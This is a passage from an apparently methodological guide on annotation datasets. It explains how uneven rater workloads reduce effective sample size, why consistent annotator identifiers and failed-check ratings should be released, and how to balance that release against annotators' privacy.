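A few people who supply a large share of the ratings can also shrink the effective sample. Suppose the team buys about 6,940 ratings without limiting workloads, and ten people supply half of them while 217 others give 16 each. At ρ = 0.1, the effective sample falls from about 2,780 to 365. Averaging each person's ratings first, then averaging across people, raises it to about 1,475. Riley and colleagues recommend equal workloads. Capping the number of ratings per person slows the project once the fastest workers reach the cap,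 but it costs much less than recruiting again.

### Releasing identifiers

Without annotator identifiers, later users of a dataset can't calculate ρ, the design effect or any annotator's tendency, and they can't hold out whole annotators when testing a model. Pandita and colleagues say that public benchmarks often omit these identifiers, which left few datasets suitable for their work.

Each worker's identifier should stay the same across batches and sessions. If a worker gets a new one for each batch of 20 comments, five batches from one person will look like the work of five people, and any calculation of the effective sample will overestimate it. The release should also include working times, the order of the items and the assignment scheme.

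It helps to keep the ratings of people who failed the quality checks, marked with the reason they failed. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered for their study, only two still had both the spammers' answers and several ratings per question. Basic documentation is also often missing. Geiger and colleagues examined how papers that trained classifiers on tweets reported their labelling, and for some questions, "no information" was among the most common answers.

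Collecting many ratings from each annotator reduces their privacy. A hundred judgements about immigration or religion can reveal a person's politics, and the risk grows with T, so the long records that are best for modelling individuals also reveal the most about them. Demographic details add to the risk, since a rare combination can identify someone. Eckman and colleagues note that even the weights derived from such details can raise confidentiality concerns.

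A team can reduce the risk by replacing platform account numbers with random codes, using broad age bands and asking annotators for consent to the release. Using new codes for every dataset stops outsiders from following a worker across projects, but it prevents researchers from combining that person's records. The team could share the most sensitive records only with researchers who sign an agreement. If even that is too risky, it can publish only the variance components, the distribution of workloads and the result of the connection check. Others could then work out the effective sample size, but they couldn't model individual annotators.
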